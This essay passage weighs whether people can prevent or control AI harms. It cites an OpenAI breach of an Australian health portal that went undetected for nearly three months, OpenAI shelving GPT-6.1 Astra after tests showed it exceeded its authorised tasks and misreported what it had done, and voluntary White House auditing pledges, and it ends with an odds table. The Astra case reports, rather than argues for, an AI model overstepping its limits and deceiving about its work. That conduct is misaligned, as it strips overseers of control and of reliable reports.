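The harm was slight. The portal held statistics, not patients' records, and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the information "not particularly sensitive". But Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion, and learned of it only because the company responsible told them. An intruder with worse intentions would have had almost three months and would not have told them. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Dangers that ended late usually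 began to end with this kind of response, but it does not show that people can prevent the first serious harm.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for prevention. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed in September that it would not release it because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's safety head, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

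The tests found a fault before release, and OpenAI gave up a launch because of it, despite being in a fierce race. The makers of leaded petrol never did anything similar. But the fault itself is worrying, because the newer model was less trustworthy than the one it was meant to replace. The decision was also OpenAI's alone, and withholding a model does not prevent accidents during testing, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

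The White House accord could make such decisions less dependent on one company. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

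This is mildly encouraging, because rival companies have accepted the same dates, and governments took far longer to get anything comparable from the asbestos or tobacco industries. But the companies have so far only promised to hire auditors, they will choose the auditors themselves, and the first auditors may start work before there are minimum standards to audit against.

### Combining the record with the base rate

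An insurer sets a new driver's premium from the accident rate of similar drivers, then relies more on the driver's own record as the years pass. The base rate, though weak, should likewise keep some influence for now because AI agents have only a short record. Much of the detailed evidence comes from one company's systems over a few months, so 19 incidents count for far less than 19 independent cases would.

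The way to combine the two is to ask how much more likely the events of 2026 would be if people were going to control AI than if they were not. That ratio multiplies the odds from the list:

| Starting estimate | Events half as likely if control succeeds | Equally likely | Twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention, 19% | 10% | 19% | 32% |
| Any control, 44% | 28% | 44% | 61% |

Minor break-ins, late discoveries, a withheld model and a set of voluntary promises are roughly what one would expect early in either future, so the starting estimates should change little. The delays in detection are a reason to lower the estimate for prevention slightly, because people can't prevent problems they don't notice, but the quick repairs and planned legislation justify a slightly higher estimate for eventual control.

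Someone with strong views about how AI works may reasonably use a ratio much further from one, but they will have to justify it with arguments from computer science. Makrehchi proposes a test that both sides could apply as more evidence arrives, under which AI remains governable if audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and is becoming ungovernable if harm grows faster than oversight.

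That test requires a rate of incidents, which a company's list of its worst discoveries cannot provide. OpenAI searched billions of its agents' runs, and nobody outside the company knows how many incidents the search missed. The new auditors could check a random sample of runs by hand at each of the six companies and repeat this a year later.
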